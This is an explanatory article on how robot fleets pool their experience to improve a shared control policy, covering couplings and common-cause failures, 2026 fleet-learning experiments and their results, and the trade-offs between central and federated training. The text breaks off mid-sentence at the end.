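# Fleets of robots that learn from one another's experience: how they adapt together, how they fail together, and how to bound them

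## What a fleet that learns together is

In fleet learning, many robots add records of their own work to a common store, a computer uses the store to improve one control program, and every robot then receives the improved program. A fleet here is a group of physical machines, such as robot arms, delivery vehicles or robotaxis, that share a control program, data or services, whether one operator runs them or several do under one scheme. Engineers build such fleets mainly because a robot learns slowly from its own experience alone. Neural networks need many examples. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, has more than 1.5 million. *How Robots Can Acquire New Skills from Their Shared Experience* (Levine, Lillicrap and Kalakrishnan, 2016) points out that one robot might need a few years to gather that many, while a group might need a few weeks. The group may also meet a wider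 range of places and objects.

A robot that works well by itself can belong to a fleet that works badly. When robots pool their experience in a shared program, every machine that runs it also carries its flaws. Machines that work in the same streets get in one another's way, and they depend on the same maps, mobile network and help desk staff.

### Policies, episodes and two ways of learning

An agent is anything that repeatedly senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot vacuum cleaner that turns when it detects a wall. An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it senses into what it does. A cheap vacuum cleaner's whole policy might be "if the bumper touches something, turn right". Course material from McGill University uses the notation π(a | s) for a policy, meaning the probability that the agent picks action a in state s. The policies in recent fleet experiments are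 too complex to write down as a sentence. Many are vision-language-action models, neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction such as "fold the shirt" and output movements of the robot's arms. When many robots run the same policy, it is called a shared policy, even if some of them briefly hold an older version.

An episode is one attempt at a task, recorded as observations, actions and an outcome. Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016) used very simple episodes in *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning*. A Google robot arm tried to pick something up. At every step it stored the camera image and the position of its gripper, and at the last step it closed the gripper and checked whether the grasp had succeeded. Every step was labeled with that result, so an attempt of ten steps gave ten training examples, all marked "success" or all marked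 "failure". The experience pool is the shared store of such records from every robot.

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce recorded actions. For one of the door-opening experiments that Levine, Lillicrap and Kalakrishnan describe, people guided each robot's arm through opening a door, and a network learned to produce similar movements from camera images. The demonstrations specify what to do at each moment, but people have to provide them, and a failed attempt contains few actions worth copying.

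Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The agent receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it did, and the training method changes the policy to make high rewards more likely. A robot that pulls at a door handle in slightly different ways, and gradually favours the ways that open the door, is doing reinforcement learning. Failures are useful because they show what to avoid. But the reward often carries very little information. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave their robots a reward of 1 when an episode ended in success and 0 otherwise, and some of the tasks, such as brewing tea, took three to five minutes. The method has to work out from that single number which movements helped.

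Real systems mix the two. The door-opening robots started from human demonstrations and then improved by practice. A fleet can also imitate itself by copying the actions from its own successful episodes.

### The learning loop

Each robot acts on the current shared policy. In Google's 2016 trial-and-error experiments, the robots also added random noise to their actions, so some attempts turned out slightly better than before and others slightly worse. Without some variation, the pooled attempts would be nearly identical, and the fleet could learn little from comparing them.

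When an episode ends, a person or an automatic check labels it. The grasping arms tested their own grasps, while operators in the 96-robot experiment described in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) marked each episode as a success or a failure. A success-or-failure label is crude. If "success" means that the parcel reached the door, an episode counts as a success even if the vehicle clipped a flowerpot on the way.

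A learner, which is the program that does the training, then draws on the pool to adjust the shared policy. In the simplest arrangement, the robots collect experience, stop while the learner trains, and start again. Yahya, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Collective Robot Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Asynchronous Guided Policy Search*, explained why this wastes the robots' time. In their system, each robot had a simple controller, tuned by trial and error to the door in front of it, and the shared network learned to reproduce what these local controllers did. Retuning a local controller took seconds, but training the shared network could take hours, during which the robots would have stood idle. Yahya and colleagues therefore had the robots keep practising and adding to the pool while the network trained on a server.

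Finally, the new version goes back to the robots, and the loop starts again. Because no part of the system waits for another, the robots may run different versions at the same time, and the pool contains episodes from older versions. Yahya and colleagues corrected for this by reweighting old episodes in training according to how likely the current policy is to act the same way.

The policy also shapes its own future training data, unlike a network trained on a fixed set of pictures. Suppose a delivery vehicle's policy learns to avoid a steep street. The pool then receives almost no episodes from that street, so if the council resurfaces it, the fleet may never learn that it has become easy to drive.

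### Robots that share data and robots that meet

Learning from one another and working alongside one another are separate things, and a group of robots can do either without the other.

Yahya and colleagues used four robots, each with its own door, so the robots affected one another only through the policy on the server. Google's grasping arms were also physically separate. They began with the same hardware, but their gripper fingers wore down differently and their cameras sat at slightly different angles. These differences helped, because they kept the network from relying on the quirks of one machine.

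Kilobots, by contrast, work together without learning. They are a few centimetres across and shuffle along on three stiff legs. Wyss Institute's *A self-organizing thousand-robot swarm* describes how 1,024 of them arranged themselves into a star and a letter K. Each robot receives a picture of the shape, then follows fixed rules for moving along the edge of the group, tracking its distance from a starting point and tracking its position relative to its neighbours. The robots constantly crowd and block one another, but their rules stay the same from one run to the next.

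A fleet of robotaxis that trains on its own driving does both, since its cars share a policy and the road. This case matters most for public safety, but experiments cover it poorly. The 2026 experiment with 96 robots kept each machine at its own workstation, so it provides good evidence about pooling but almost none about crowding. Swarm research has the reverse gap, in learning. In *Reflections on the future of swarm robotics*, Dorigo, Theraulaz and Trianni (2020) still listed swarms that learn the best collective behaviour for themselves as a forecast, for 2020 to 2025.

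Swarm robotics and cloud robotics have separate histories. Dorigo and colleagues date the phrase "swarm robotics" to 1991, and the field grew quickly after 2000. An early European project, Swarm-bots, built up to 20 robots that could latch on to each other and pull together. Cloud robotics, which lets robots draw on data and computing power over a network, emerged around 2010. *A Survey of Research on Cloud Robotics and Automation* lists "collective robot learning", in which robots share their trajectories, control policies and outcomes, among the field's four main benefits. Google applied this idea on a large scale in 2016, when between 6 and 14 robot arms at a time made more than 800,000 grasp attempts in two months. Later systems extended the method from grasping to several tasks. By May 2026 Wang and colleagues had 16 two-armed robots improving a single policy for eight tasks, and the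 96-robot experiment followed in October.

### Three couplings in a delivery fleet

A coupling is any path by which one robot's behaviour affects another. A hypothetical company helps distinguish the main ones. It runs 800 small electric delivery vehicles in one city, 200 from each of four depots. The vehicles all run the same policy, which the company updates every week, and they use one map service and one mobile network. When a vehicle cannot determine what to do, it stops and requests help from a remote assistance centre, where 25 people answer these requests.

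Vehicles in a fleet can affect one another through the policy they share. In January, ploughed snow narrows the streets in the north of the city, and the vehicles there get through by driving close to the kerb. They deliver their parcels, so their episodes go into the pool as successes. The following week, vehicles in the south, where no snow has fallen, also start to drive closer to the kerb, where people are standing at bus stops. This coupling works at any distance and between vehicles that have never met, but only as fast as new versions of the policy go out.

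Robots in a fleet can affect one another through the physical world without exchanging any data. For example, when one vehicle waits for a loading bay, three more may queue behind it and block a junction that other vehicles need. This takes a minute or two, and it would happen even if every vehicle ran a different policy.

*Shared services.* Suppose each question to the assistance centre takes three minutes to answer, so 25 people can handle 500 questions an hour. On an ordinary day each vehicle sends one question every four hours, which makes 200 an hour, and hardly any vehicle has to wait. Then a street festival missing from the map causes 300 vehicles to send questions within a few minutes. The centre needs 36 minutes to answer them all, and a vehicle on the far side of the city with a simple question about a parked van has to wait behind them.

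One of these couplings can also lead to another. Vehicles that share a policy tend to make the same choice in the same situation, so they turn up in the same places, and if they get stuck there, they send their questions at the same time.

### What a test of one vehicle misses

Emergent behaviour is a pattern in the fleet that is not written into any single robot's policy and appears only when robots interact. Designers may want this behaviour. No Kilobot has an overhead view of the star it helps to form, but the researchers proved mathematically that the individual rules would lead to the right shape. The Kilobots also produced traffic jams, which were not part of any rule and which, according to the Wyss Institute, became much more common in a large group. The designers had to add rules for clearing them. Engineers can program only the individual robots, but they care about the behaviour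 of the group. Dorigo and colleagues call this the micro-macro problem and think it is probably the hardest part of designing a swarm.

The delivery fleet can run into the same trouble. Suppose its policy has learned to turn into the nearest side street when the street ahead stays blocked for 30 seconds. This saves a single vehicle several minutes. One afternoon a lorry breaks down on a main road, and 40 of the fleet's vehicles reach it within a quarter of an hour. They all turn into the same side street, which has room for 12. The street fills, and after being blocked for 30 seconds, the vehicles in it look for another side street. Testing each of the company's 800 vehicles alone on that road would not have revealed the problem, because the detour works for a single vehicle.

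A common-cause failure occurs when many robots fail together because one condition affects them all, even if the robots never interact. According to Electropedia's *common cause failures* (2015), an entry in an international dictionary of engineering terms, the possibility of such failures makes redundancy less effective. A spare is little help if whatever broke the original breaks the spare as well.

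Testing a single vehicle can't show whether a whole fleet will fail together. Suppose each of 800 delivery vehicles is out of action for one hour in every thousand. If the causes are independent, such as flat tyres and dead batteries, an average of 0.8 vehicles are down at any time, and ten or more are down together less than a ten-millionth of the time. Now suppose the only cause is a shared map service that fails for one hour in every thousand and halts every vehicle. The average is still 0.8, and a tester who followed one vehicle for a year would record the same failure rate in both cases, but in the second case all 800 vehicles stop in the streets at once. A power cut can also affect many vehicles together, as in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, when robotaxis came to a halt.

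Nuclear engineers have dealt with this problem for decades. For two failures A and B, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System* starts from the rule P(A and B) = P(B | A) × P(A), where P(B | A) is the probability of B given that A has happened. Assuming independence means replacing P(B | A) with P(B). This is correct for the flat tyres, and the chance that two particular vehicles are down together is one in a million. For the map service, P(B | A) is 1, so the chance is one in a thousand. On this measure, assuming independence would make the second fleet look a thousand times safer than it is.

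In the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's manual, such failures have a root cause and a coupling factor, the condition that exposes several components to that cause. In its example, two pressure relief valves fail to open because someone set both of them too high. For the delivery fleet, the root cause might be a corrupted map file, and the coupling factor that all 800 vehicles download the same file. Better checks on the file would make every vehicle more reliable, but the Commission notes that defences against root causes do not necessarily reduce the share of failures that occur together. To reduce that share, the company has to address the coupling factor, for instance by keeping half the fleet on yesterday's map until the new one has proved reliable.

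## Turning the fleet's experience into a better shared policy

Once a fleet has pooled its episodes, its engineers have to decide which episodes should change the shared policy, and how. They can train the policy to copy the episodes that went well and ignore the rest, or they can train a second network to estimate how promising each recorded action was, which lets them use the failures too. Researchers tried both approaches on real robots in 2026, along with a method that falls between the two.

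All of these methods start by training a vision-language-action model to imitate operators who drive the robots by remote control, because general training usually leaves the model poor at any particular job. But a small error takes the robot into a situation that no demonstration covers, where it makes a larger one. So in the next step, called HG-DAgger, the robots try the job themselves while an operator watches and takes over when one is about to fail. By taking over, the operator demonstrates the right actions in the situations that the policy handles badly.

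Such corrections can improve a policy far more than extra demonstrations do. *SOP* (2026), which describes a system for training a policy on a fleet while the robots work, started from a half-trained policy that succeeded at about 57% of shop restocking attempts. Another 80 hours of demonstrations raised this to 61%, whereas three hours of practice with corrections raised it to 80%. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, demonstrations alone gave a mean success rate of 36.3% over five tasks, and corrections raised it to 81.0%. But corrections take a lot of labour. In the correction episodes for one of those tasks, packing a phone, people were controlling the robot in 58% of the recorded frames. A fleet twice the size would need about twice as many people standing by.

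### Copying successes, guided by failures

Researchers from Tsinghua University, Infinigence AI and the robot maker AgiBot published Collective Experience Learning in October 2026. It starts after people stop correcting the robots. The robots keep working but get no more actions to copy, so the policy learns only from what the robots did themselves. The algorithm has four steps, which run continuously.

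After an operator labels an episode as a success or failure, it goes to a central learner. In federated learning, each robot would instead do some of the training itself. Successful episodes enter the experience pool, which keeps only the most recent ones. The policy is trained to copy the actions in a failed episode only if an operator mislabels it as a success.

*Encoding.* To compare moments from different episodes, the learner turns each one into a list of numbers. It runs the camera images through a frozen copy of the policy's vision network, averages each camera's 16 × 16 grid of features down to 4 × 4, and appends the robot's joint positions. Two moments have similar lists if the scenes look alike and the arms are in similar poses. The copy has to stay frozen because the policy keeps changing, and lists from different versions of its vision network would not be comparable.

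When a robot fails, for example by knocking the lid off a phone box, the algorithm searches the successful episodes for stretches that resemble the failure. It uses up to three seconds of the failed episode, ending a third of a second before the recording stops. Because robots move at different speeds, the algorithm pairs each frame of the failure with one frame of the successful episode, moving ahead one or two frames each time, so a match can last up to twice as long as the failed stretch. It scores each match by the average distance between paired frames, keeps the best stretch from each of the ten closest episodes, and adds a second of recording before and after each one. In a large fleet, most of these stretches will come from other robots.

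*Weighted training.* The policy produces movements in one-second chunks of 30 frames, and every successful chunk in the pool has a priority, w. After each failure for which the search finds a match, the learner updates all the priorities:

wᵢ(new) = ρ × wᵢ(old) + Σ |Aᵢ ∩ R| / H

Here Aᵢ is the set of frames in chunk i, R is a retrieved stretch, and the sum runs over all the stretches just retrieved. H is the length of a chunk, 30 frames, and ρ is 0.88. A new chunk enters the pool with a priority of 0.5. The learner then picks chunks to train on with probability

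P(i) = wᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼ

and adjusts the policy to make the recorded actions in those chunks more likely.

Take a pool of only three chunks, each with priority 0.5, so that the learner picks each of them a third of the time. Chunk A shows a lid going onto a box, chunk B the moment before, and chunk C a cable going into its compartment. A robot drops a lid, and the search retrieves a stretch that contains all of A, 12 frames of B and nothing of C. The new priorities are:

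- A: 0.88 × 0.5 + 30/30 = 1.44
- B: 0.88 × 0.5 + 12/30 = 0.84
- C: 0.88 × 0.5 + 0 = 0.44

The three priorities add up to 2.72, so the learner now picks A 53% of the time, B 31% and C 16%. If another robot drops a lid in the same way, A rises to 60% and C falls to 10%. Priorities cannot grow without limit, since even a chunk that matched every failure would level off at 1/(1 − 0.88), or about 8.3. The formula also favours recent experience. If the next ten failures all matched other chunks, C's priority would fall from 0.44 to about 0.12, while a new recording of the same cable would start at 0.5.

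The researchers give a mathematical reason to expect this weighting to help. Suppose every stage of a task must succeed, and stage k fails with probability φₖ once the robot reaches it. The whole task then succeeds with probability J = (1 − φ₁)(1 − φ₂)(1 − φ₃)… If the policy can improve each stage separately, a small training step on a successful example of stage k raises J in proportion to φₖ². One factor of φₖ reflects how much that stage limits the whole task's success, and the other reflects how much the policy still has to learn from an example of it. A training step on a stage that fails 20% of the time therefore raises J 16 times as much as a step on one that fails 5% of the time. The proof covers a single small step on successes from the current policy, and it assumes that the search picks out the weak stages.

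### Results on five tasks

The experiment used AgiBot G2 robots, which have two arms and three cameras, on five tabletop tasks, with a separate policy for each task. Phone packaging was the hardest to complete without a mistake, with ten steps that take two to three minutes in total. A robot that skipped a step or did one out of order failed the trial. Each policy had 120 trials without human help, 60 on each of two robots that had supplied no training data, so the results also show whether a policy works on robots it wasn't trained on.

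| Task | Robots in training | Before | After | People driving the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower arrangement | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Clothes folding | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% | 82.5% |
| Phone charging | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% | 71.7% |
| Stool assembly | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| Phone packaging | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% | 75.0% |
| Mean | | 81.0% | 97.3% | 80.7% |

Phone charging accounts for nearly half of the rise in the mean. Flower arrangement went from 118 successes to 119, which is not evidence of improvement. The last column comes from six operators working by remote control, whose results varied widely. At phone packaging, the weakest succeeded in 5 of 20 attempts, while two others each succeeded in 19.

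The 98.3% for phone packaging means 118 successes in 120 trials. The Wilson formula gives a 95% confidence interval for a proportion p from n trials:

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 118 out of 120, this interval runs from 94.1% to 99.5%. For the starting policy's 95 out of 120, it runs from 71.1% to 85.5%, so the improvement is well beyond what luck would plausibly explain. The final policy's reliability is much less certain, because its interval is compatible with anything from one spoiled package in 17 to one in about 220. The interval also accounts only for luck in the trials. All 120 trials took place on two robots, and a second training run with the same fleet might have produced a somewhat better or worse policy.

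### When copying made the policy worse

In all five tasks, the smallest fleet ended up with a worse policy than the one it started with. With eight robots, the success rate fell from 81.7% to 75.0% in stool assembly and from 79.2% to 70.8% in phone packaging. With two robots, it fell from 60% to 40% in phone charging. Some of the other drops were only two or three trials and could be due to chance, but chance is less likely to explain a drop in all five tasks. The researchers suspect that a small fleet collects too few kinds of success to match its failures. The formula would make this worse, because the search always takes the ten closest episodes, however distant they are, and a poor match adds as much priority as a good one.

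They also changed one part of the method at a time, using phone packaging with 16 robots.

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | 79.2% |
| Full method | 86.7% |
| No failure-guided search, all successes equally likely | 64.2% |
| No extra second before and after each match | 57.5% |
| Priorities fade faster (ρ = 0.8) | 70.8% |
| Priorities fade more slowly (ρ = 0.95) | 82.5% |
| Robots get a new policy every 100 training steps instead of 500 | 75.0% |
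| Robots get a new policy every 1,500 training steps | 80.0% |

Four of the six altered versions did worse than no training at all. The version without the search lost 15 percentage points after a day of copying successes at random. The mathematical argument implies that a policy should improve by copying its own successes, but it covers only one small step on fresh data. The learner took thousands of steps on a pool of data that came partly from older versions of the policy.

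Updating the robots too often or too rarely also gave worse results. Robots that wait a long time for a new version keep collecting experience with an outdated one, and the researchers think that very frequent changes leave too little experience from each version. The evidence against rare updates is weaker, since it rests on a difference of eight trials in 120. Even the full method's gain with 16 robots, from 95 successes to 104, could be luck. The convincing gains in phone packaging came with larger fleets, but the researchers did not repeat these variations with them, so the search may matter more or less there than it does in the table.

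Operators no longer had to drive the robots, but they still had to judge each episode, put the phone, box and accessories back in place, monitor safety and deal with faults. During the 96-robot run, the fleet completed 9,834 episodes in one working day, or about 24 a minute, and had 30 robot faults. This work grows in proportion to the size of the fleet, as corrections do, but it takes less skill.

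### Learning what each action is worth

Copying works poorly when the effects of a mistake show up late. A robot making tea may grip the pot badly in the first minute and spill in the fourth. A search that starts from the last three seconds of the episode, which show the spill, will find better ways of pouring but miss the bad grip. Wang and colleagues use cases like this to argue that a fleet should learn from everything its robots do, including retries, recoveries and half-finished attempts.

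Learning While Deploying trains a single policy on four kinds of shop restocking, on making tea, juice and cocktails, and on packing shoes. Training began with 652.5 hours of old recordings, about a third of which showed failures. Operators had caused many of these failures deliberately to explore what could go wrong. The fleet of 16 AgiBot G1 robots then practised for four hours, which added about 60 robot-hours. Operators could step in, and the system trained on their corrections as ordinary experience.

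The system centres on a value function, Q(s, a), a network that estimates how well things will go if the robot, in situation s, carries out the one-second chunk of movement a. A finished task earns a reward of 1, which is multiplied by γ = 0.9999 for every time step until the finish, at 30 steps a second. An action that is sure to lead to success in three minutes therefore has a value of 0.9999⁵⁴⁰⁰, or about 0.58, compared with about 0.84 if success is one minute away. The value rises as the robot gets closer to finishing, and faster routes score higher than slower ones.

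Since the reward comes only at the end, the network has to work backwards. For each recorded chunk, training pulls Q towards the target

y = r + γᴴ × V(s′)

where r is any reward the chunk earned, H is again 30 steps, and V(s′) is the value of the situation it led to. The moments just before a spill get a low value, then the moments before those, and eventually the bad grip does too. The method can also join up pieces of different episodes. If one robot made a good start and then failed, and another fumbled the start but finished well, the value function can still learn that the good start was worth something.

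V(s′) depends on what the robot will do next, so estimating it requires an assumption about that action. Wang and colleagues train a network to predict the distribution of values among the actions recorded in similar situations, and they use a fairly high point in that distribution, the τ-quantile. Averaging over all recorded actions would count every clumsy attempt, while assuming the best imaginable action would mean relying on the network's estimates for movements that no robot has ever made. Suppose the pool contains ten actions for a situation, five worth 0.2, three worth 0.5 and two worth 0.8. The average is 0.41. With τ = 0.6 the target uses 0.5, and with τ = 0.9 it uses 0.8. They set τ at about 0.6 for the old recordings and 0.9 for live practice, and lowered it wherever the distribution was wide and the estimate therefore doubtful. Their method, Distributional Implicit Value Learning,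 scored 0.91 on the four long tasks, while a version that predicted a single number instead of a distribution scored 0.78.

A value function can rate actions, but the robot still needs a policy that produces them. The ideal new policy would be

π*(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a) / λ)

where π₀ is the policy that came out of imitation and λ controls how far the new one may move away from it. Take two actions, worth 0.8 and 0.2, that were equally likely under π₀. With λ = 2, the setting in the experiment, the better one becomes 1.35 times as likely as the other. An action that π₀ would never take stays excluded whatever its estimated value, which gives some protection against mistakes in Q.

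The learner cannot calculate this formula directly, because a chunk contains hundreds of numbers and there are far too many possible chunks to compare. Instead, it takes a chunk that π₀ has produced and uses Q to work out which small changes would raise its value. The policy makes a chunk by starting from random numbers and refining them over several steps. A technique called adjoint matching converts the changes into a correction for each step, and the policy learns each correction separately. This avoids sending the signal from Q back through the whole chain of steps at once, which is slow and tends to be unstable.

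Wang and colleagues report an average success rate of 95%, but this figure combines two measures. For restocking, it is the share of episodes that succeeded. For the long tasks, evaluators scored each step 1, 0.5 or 0 and averaged the scores, so a robot that always failed one step of eight would score 0.875 without ever finishing the task. The 95% is therefore not comparable to the 97.3% from Collective Experience Learning, which counts only completed tasks. The average score on the long tasks was 0.91, a large gain over the 0.68 for a policy trained on demonstrations alone and the 0.73 for one trained with corrections. The long tasks also took 24 seconds less on average.

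The reward does not account for safety. A robot that splashes hot water but finishes making the tea gets the same reward as one that finishes without splashing, and Wang and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method.

### Telling the policy which actions were good

RECAP, a method from the company Physical Intelligence, also trains a value function but uses it only to label the data. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the value function predicts how many more time steps a robot needs to finish. The robot loses 1 point per step and many more if it fails. An action's advantage is the drop in predicted remaining steps minus the steps taken. If a robot folding a shirt has 600 steps to go, and 50 steps later has 500 to go, the advantage is 100 − 50 = +50. If it instead drops the shirt and has 700 to go after those 50 steps, the advantage is −100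 − 50 = −150.

The learner compares each advantage with a threshold and labels the action "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". Human corrections are labeled positive regardless of the value function's estimate. The learner then trains the policy to reproduce every action, good or bad, given its label. When the robot is working, the policy always receives the positive label, so it produces the kind of action that had that label in training. This lets the policy learn from every recording without passing a signal from the value function through the steps that generate movements.

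RECAP more than doubled the number of successful attempts per hour at making espresso and folding mixed laundry, and roughly halved the failures. It also worked without corrections, increasing the output of four robots folding T-shirts by 50% over two rounds of 300 unaided episodes. RECAP responds more slowly than the other two systems because it collects a batch of episodes and retrains before sending out a new policy. Each retraining starts from the original general model, which Amin and colleagues found helped keep the policy from drifting over several rounds.

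They also ran the closest thing to a direct test of copying good actions against learning from all the data. On the same laundry data, they trained a policy by advantage-weighted regression, which copies good actions heavily and mostly ignores bad ones. It reached a reasonable success rate but worked more slowly than the RECAP policy. A successful episode can contain a lot of hesitation, and a policy that copies the episode copies the hesitation too. The results for Collective Experience Learning are all success rates, so they would not reveal this kind of slowness.

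### Which method suits which fleet

Nobody has yet run Collective Experience Learning and Learning While Deploying on the same tasks, but each team built its own version of RECAP and outperformed it. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, RECAP averaged 85.8% over the five tasks, against 97.3% for the new method. But this version of RECAP had one round of training, and for phone packaging it had 458 new episodes besides 978 from the correction stage, while the new method had 9,834. A third method in the same comparison used a single robot to learn small adjustments on top of a frozen policy. After about 40 episodes of phone packaging with frequent human corrections, it reached 85.0%, almost as good as failure-guided copying with 16 robots. The comparison shows that copying can make good use of a large amount of easily collected experience, but not that it gets more out of each episode.

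The other comparisons disagree on how value learning compares with plain corrections. Within the *SOP* system, corrections outperformed RECAP, most clearly at restocking, where the robots handle hundreds of products and an accurate value function is hard to learn. Wang and colleagues found that the two performed about equally on average, with RECAP somewhat ahead on the long tasks. AgiBot took part in all three fleet experiments, so the experiments are not independent of one another.

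One reason to use a value function instead of copying is that copying needs successful episodes, which can be rare. After demonstrations alone, the phone packaging policy succeeded in 2 trials out of 120, and at that rate even 9,834 episodes would have produced only about 160 successes. A value function can also learn from the other 9,700 or so, and it can help trace a failure back to an early mistake, which matters more in longer tasks. But it is another network that can be wrong, and its errors are hard to see. With copying, an engineer investigating a change in the policy can look up which recorded moments got more weight and watch them.

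If a fleet is large enough, repeats a few fairly short jobs and already gets most of them right, failure-guided copying is probably the best method. The case for a value function is stronger when jobs last several minutes or the robots seldom complete them. Neither method helps with harm that the label doesn't record, such as the delivery vehicle clipping the flowerpot.

### Do more robots make a better policy?

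In phone packaging, policies produced by larger fleets failed less often. Failures in 120 trials fell from 59 with 4 robots to 35 with 8 robots, 16 with 16, 9 with 32, 6 with 64 and 2 with 96. They roughly halved with each doubling of the fleet. Neighbouring results are too close to tell apart (64 and 96 robots differ by four trials), but the trend is clear.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported for the news agency Xinhua, in *百台机器人如何“向同伴学习”？* ("How do a hundred robots 'learn from their peers'?"), that success rose from 86.7% to 98.3% in the same training time when the fleet grew from 16 robots to nearly 100. But each robot collected for as long as before, so 96 robots supplied about six times as much experience as 16. It is therefore unclear whether the improvement came from having more robots, with their slightly different cameras and joints, or simply from having more episodes. To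 find out, someone would have to run 16 robots for six times as long and compare the results. The answer would help a company decide whether to buy more robots or run the ones it has for longer.

*SOP* hints that extra robots mainly save time. One robot needed 173.6 minutes to reach 80% success at restocking, two needed 126.5 and four needed 71.7. That is 174, 253 and 287 robot-minutes in total, so four robots were 2.4 times as fast as one but used 65% more experience. If variety between robots made each episode more valuable, the total should have gone down. The evidence is weak because the learner also had less time to train on what the larger fleet collected.

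Results from the correction stage of the 96-robot project suggest the opposite. When all the corrections came from a single robot, success on the two test robots fell from 15.8% to 0.8% in phone charging and from 63.3% to 1.7% in stool assembly. The policies had apparently adapted to one machine and one operator. With corrections from four robots, success reached 59.2% in phone charging and 80.0% in stool assembly. Variety very likely mattered here, though the amount of data also quadrupled. But going from 8 to 16 robots lowered success in stool assembly from 80.0% to 63.3%, possibly because the operators could no longer keep up. The small fleets in the later stage started from a policy that people had corrected on up to 16 robots, so they had already benefited from some variety before they collected any data.

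This variety was narrow, because the robots were all the same model and worked at one site, each at its own workstation. The proof behind the retrieval method assumes that the environment behaves the same way whatever the policy does. That was reasonable for robots that didn't interact, because a new version changed how each one packed a phone but didn't affect its neighbour's table. The assumption would not hold for the 800 delivery vehicles. Part of the traffic around each vehicle is the rest of the fleet, so when they all switch to a new version, the traffic changes too, and detours that the pool records as successes may stop working.

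## Choosing where the learning happens

In the 96-robot experiment, every recording went to one central learner. This suited a fleet that worked at a single site with a dedicated link to a data centre. Other fleets have slower connections, or work in homes and factories whose owners don't want video to leave the building. These fleets can use federated learning, in which each robot trains a neural network on its own recordings and sends only the updated network to a server, which averages the results. The robots can also exchange networks directly with others nearby, without a server.

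### Sending every recording to one learner

A typical phone-packaging episode in *Learning from Fleet Experience* took up 1.58 GB, and each robot finished one about every four minutes, so each produced data at 53 megabits a second. The whole fleet produced about 5 gigabits a second, a sixth of what its link could carry, and about 15 terabytes over the day. At the same rate per robot, the 800 delivery vehicles would need 42 gigabits a second.

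A fleet could probably get by with much less. An episode has about 3,500 time steps, and the three camera images at each step take up 0.45 MB uncompressed, which accounts for almost all of the 1.58 GB. Video compression should make the recordings several times smaller, though the lost detail might harm the policy. The delivery vehicles could also store the day's episodes and upload them by cable at the depot.

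A delivery vehicle should run its policy on board, because its actions can't wait for a network link. A broken link then only delays its learning. In the 96-robot experiment, the policy ran in the cloud, so the robots couldn't move without the link, and most sets of movements took 200 to 250 milliseconds to come back.

Whoever runs the central learner can see everything the robots recorded. *FedVLA* (2025), which describes a federated method for vision-language-action models, warns that recordings from homes often expose private information. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) note in *RoboFL* that recordings can also reveal a factory's proprietary procedures.

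Central learning depends on one server, but it can tolerate the loss of individual robots. During the 96-robot run, a fault occurred in the fleet every 22 minutes on average, yet faults took up only 1.3% of the robots' time because the others carried on. The researchers replayed the day's timings as if every policy update had to wait for one more episode from each robot. Under that rule, the fleet would have collected only 33% as many episodes. Even without the faults and unusually long pauses, it would have collected only 78% as many, because some episodes take longer than others.

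Firewalls can also keep robots from reaching the learner. *USER* (Zang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tunnels through firewalls and stores recordings on disk so that training can resume after an interruption.

### Sending networks instead of recordings

The standard federated method, federated averaging, repeats four steps:

1. The server sends the current network weights, θ, to every robot.
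2. Robot k trains on its own recordings for H steps. At each step it makes the change θₖ ← θₖ − ηgₖ, where gₖ is the direction in which its error rises fastest and η is the step size.
3. The robot sends back θₖ and the number of examples it used, nₖ.
4. The server computes the new weights, θ = Σ (nₖ / n) θₖ, where n is the total number of examples.

If a robot with 300 examples ends up with a weight of 2.0 and a robot with 100 examples ends up with 4.0, the new weight is 2.5. With H = 1, the method is equivalent to central training, provided each robot computes gₖ from all its data. A larger H reduces communication but lets the robots' weights diverge more between averages.

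Whether this reduces the data sent depends on the size of the policy. In *Robot Fleet Learning via Policy Merging*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) contrasted terabytes of recordings a day with megabytes of weights. Policies are much larger now. In *An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning*, Duan, Xie and colleagues (2026) worked with π0.5, which has more than three billion weights and takes up 7.24 GB each time it is sent. They also tried low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The adapter took up 0.24 GB.

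| What one robot sends and receives | Data |
|---|---|
| One phone-packaging episode | 1.58 GB |
| A day of episodes in the 96-robot run (about 102) | 162 GB |
| 100 rounds of federated averaging, whole network | 1,448 GB |
| 100 rounds of federated averaging, adapter only | 48 GB |

Duan and colleagues used 100 rounds in many of their simulated comparisons. Exchanging the whole network 100 times would take nine times as much data as sending every episode of a working day uncompressed. Using the adapter saves data. With π0.5, it matched the 97.5% success of full training in simulation but needed roughly 20 more rounds. With SmolVLA, a smaller model, it lowered success from 75.25% to 55.25%.

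Each robot or site also needs a computer that can do the training. Zhang and colleagues measured a peak of 8.3 GiB of graphics memory when training a single adapter on a three-billion-weight model.

The server receives no video, but this does not guarantee privacy. *Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Khodadadian, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes the method as preserving privacy because recordings stay with the robots. But Zhang and colleagues claim no formal guarantee for their own system and warn that an attacker might still extract information from the updates.

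Basic federated averaging also makes the server wait for every robot in each round, so a robot with a flat battery can hold up the whole fleet unless the server sets a deadline and leaves it out. Hostile updates are another danger, though some averaging rules resist them. Ordinary network trouble may matter less. In *Federated TD Learning over Finite-Rate Erasure Channels*, Dal Fabbro, Mitra and Pappas (2023) proved that robots evaluating a fixed policy still benefit fully from one another's experience when the network compresses some messages and loses others.

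### When N robots learn N times as fast

Khodadadian and colleagues worked out how much that benefit is for several basic kinds of reinforcement learning. Suppose N robots each take T steps and average their estimates after every K steps. When they are estimating how well a fixed policy does, the expected squared error is at most

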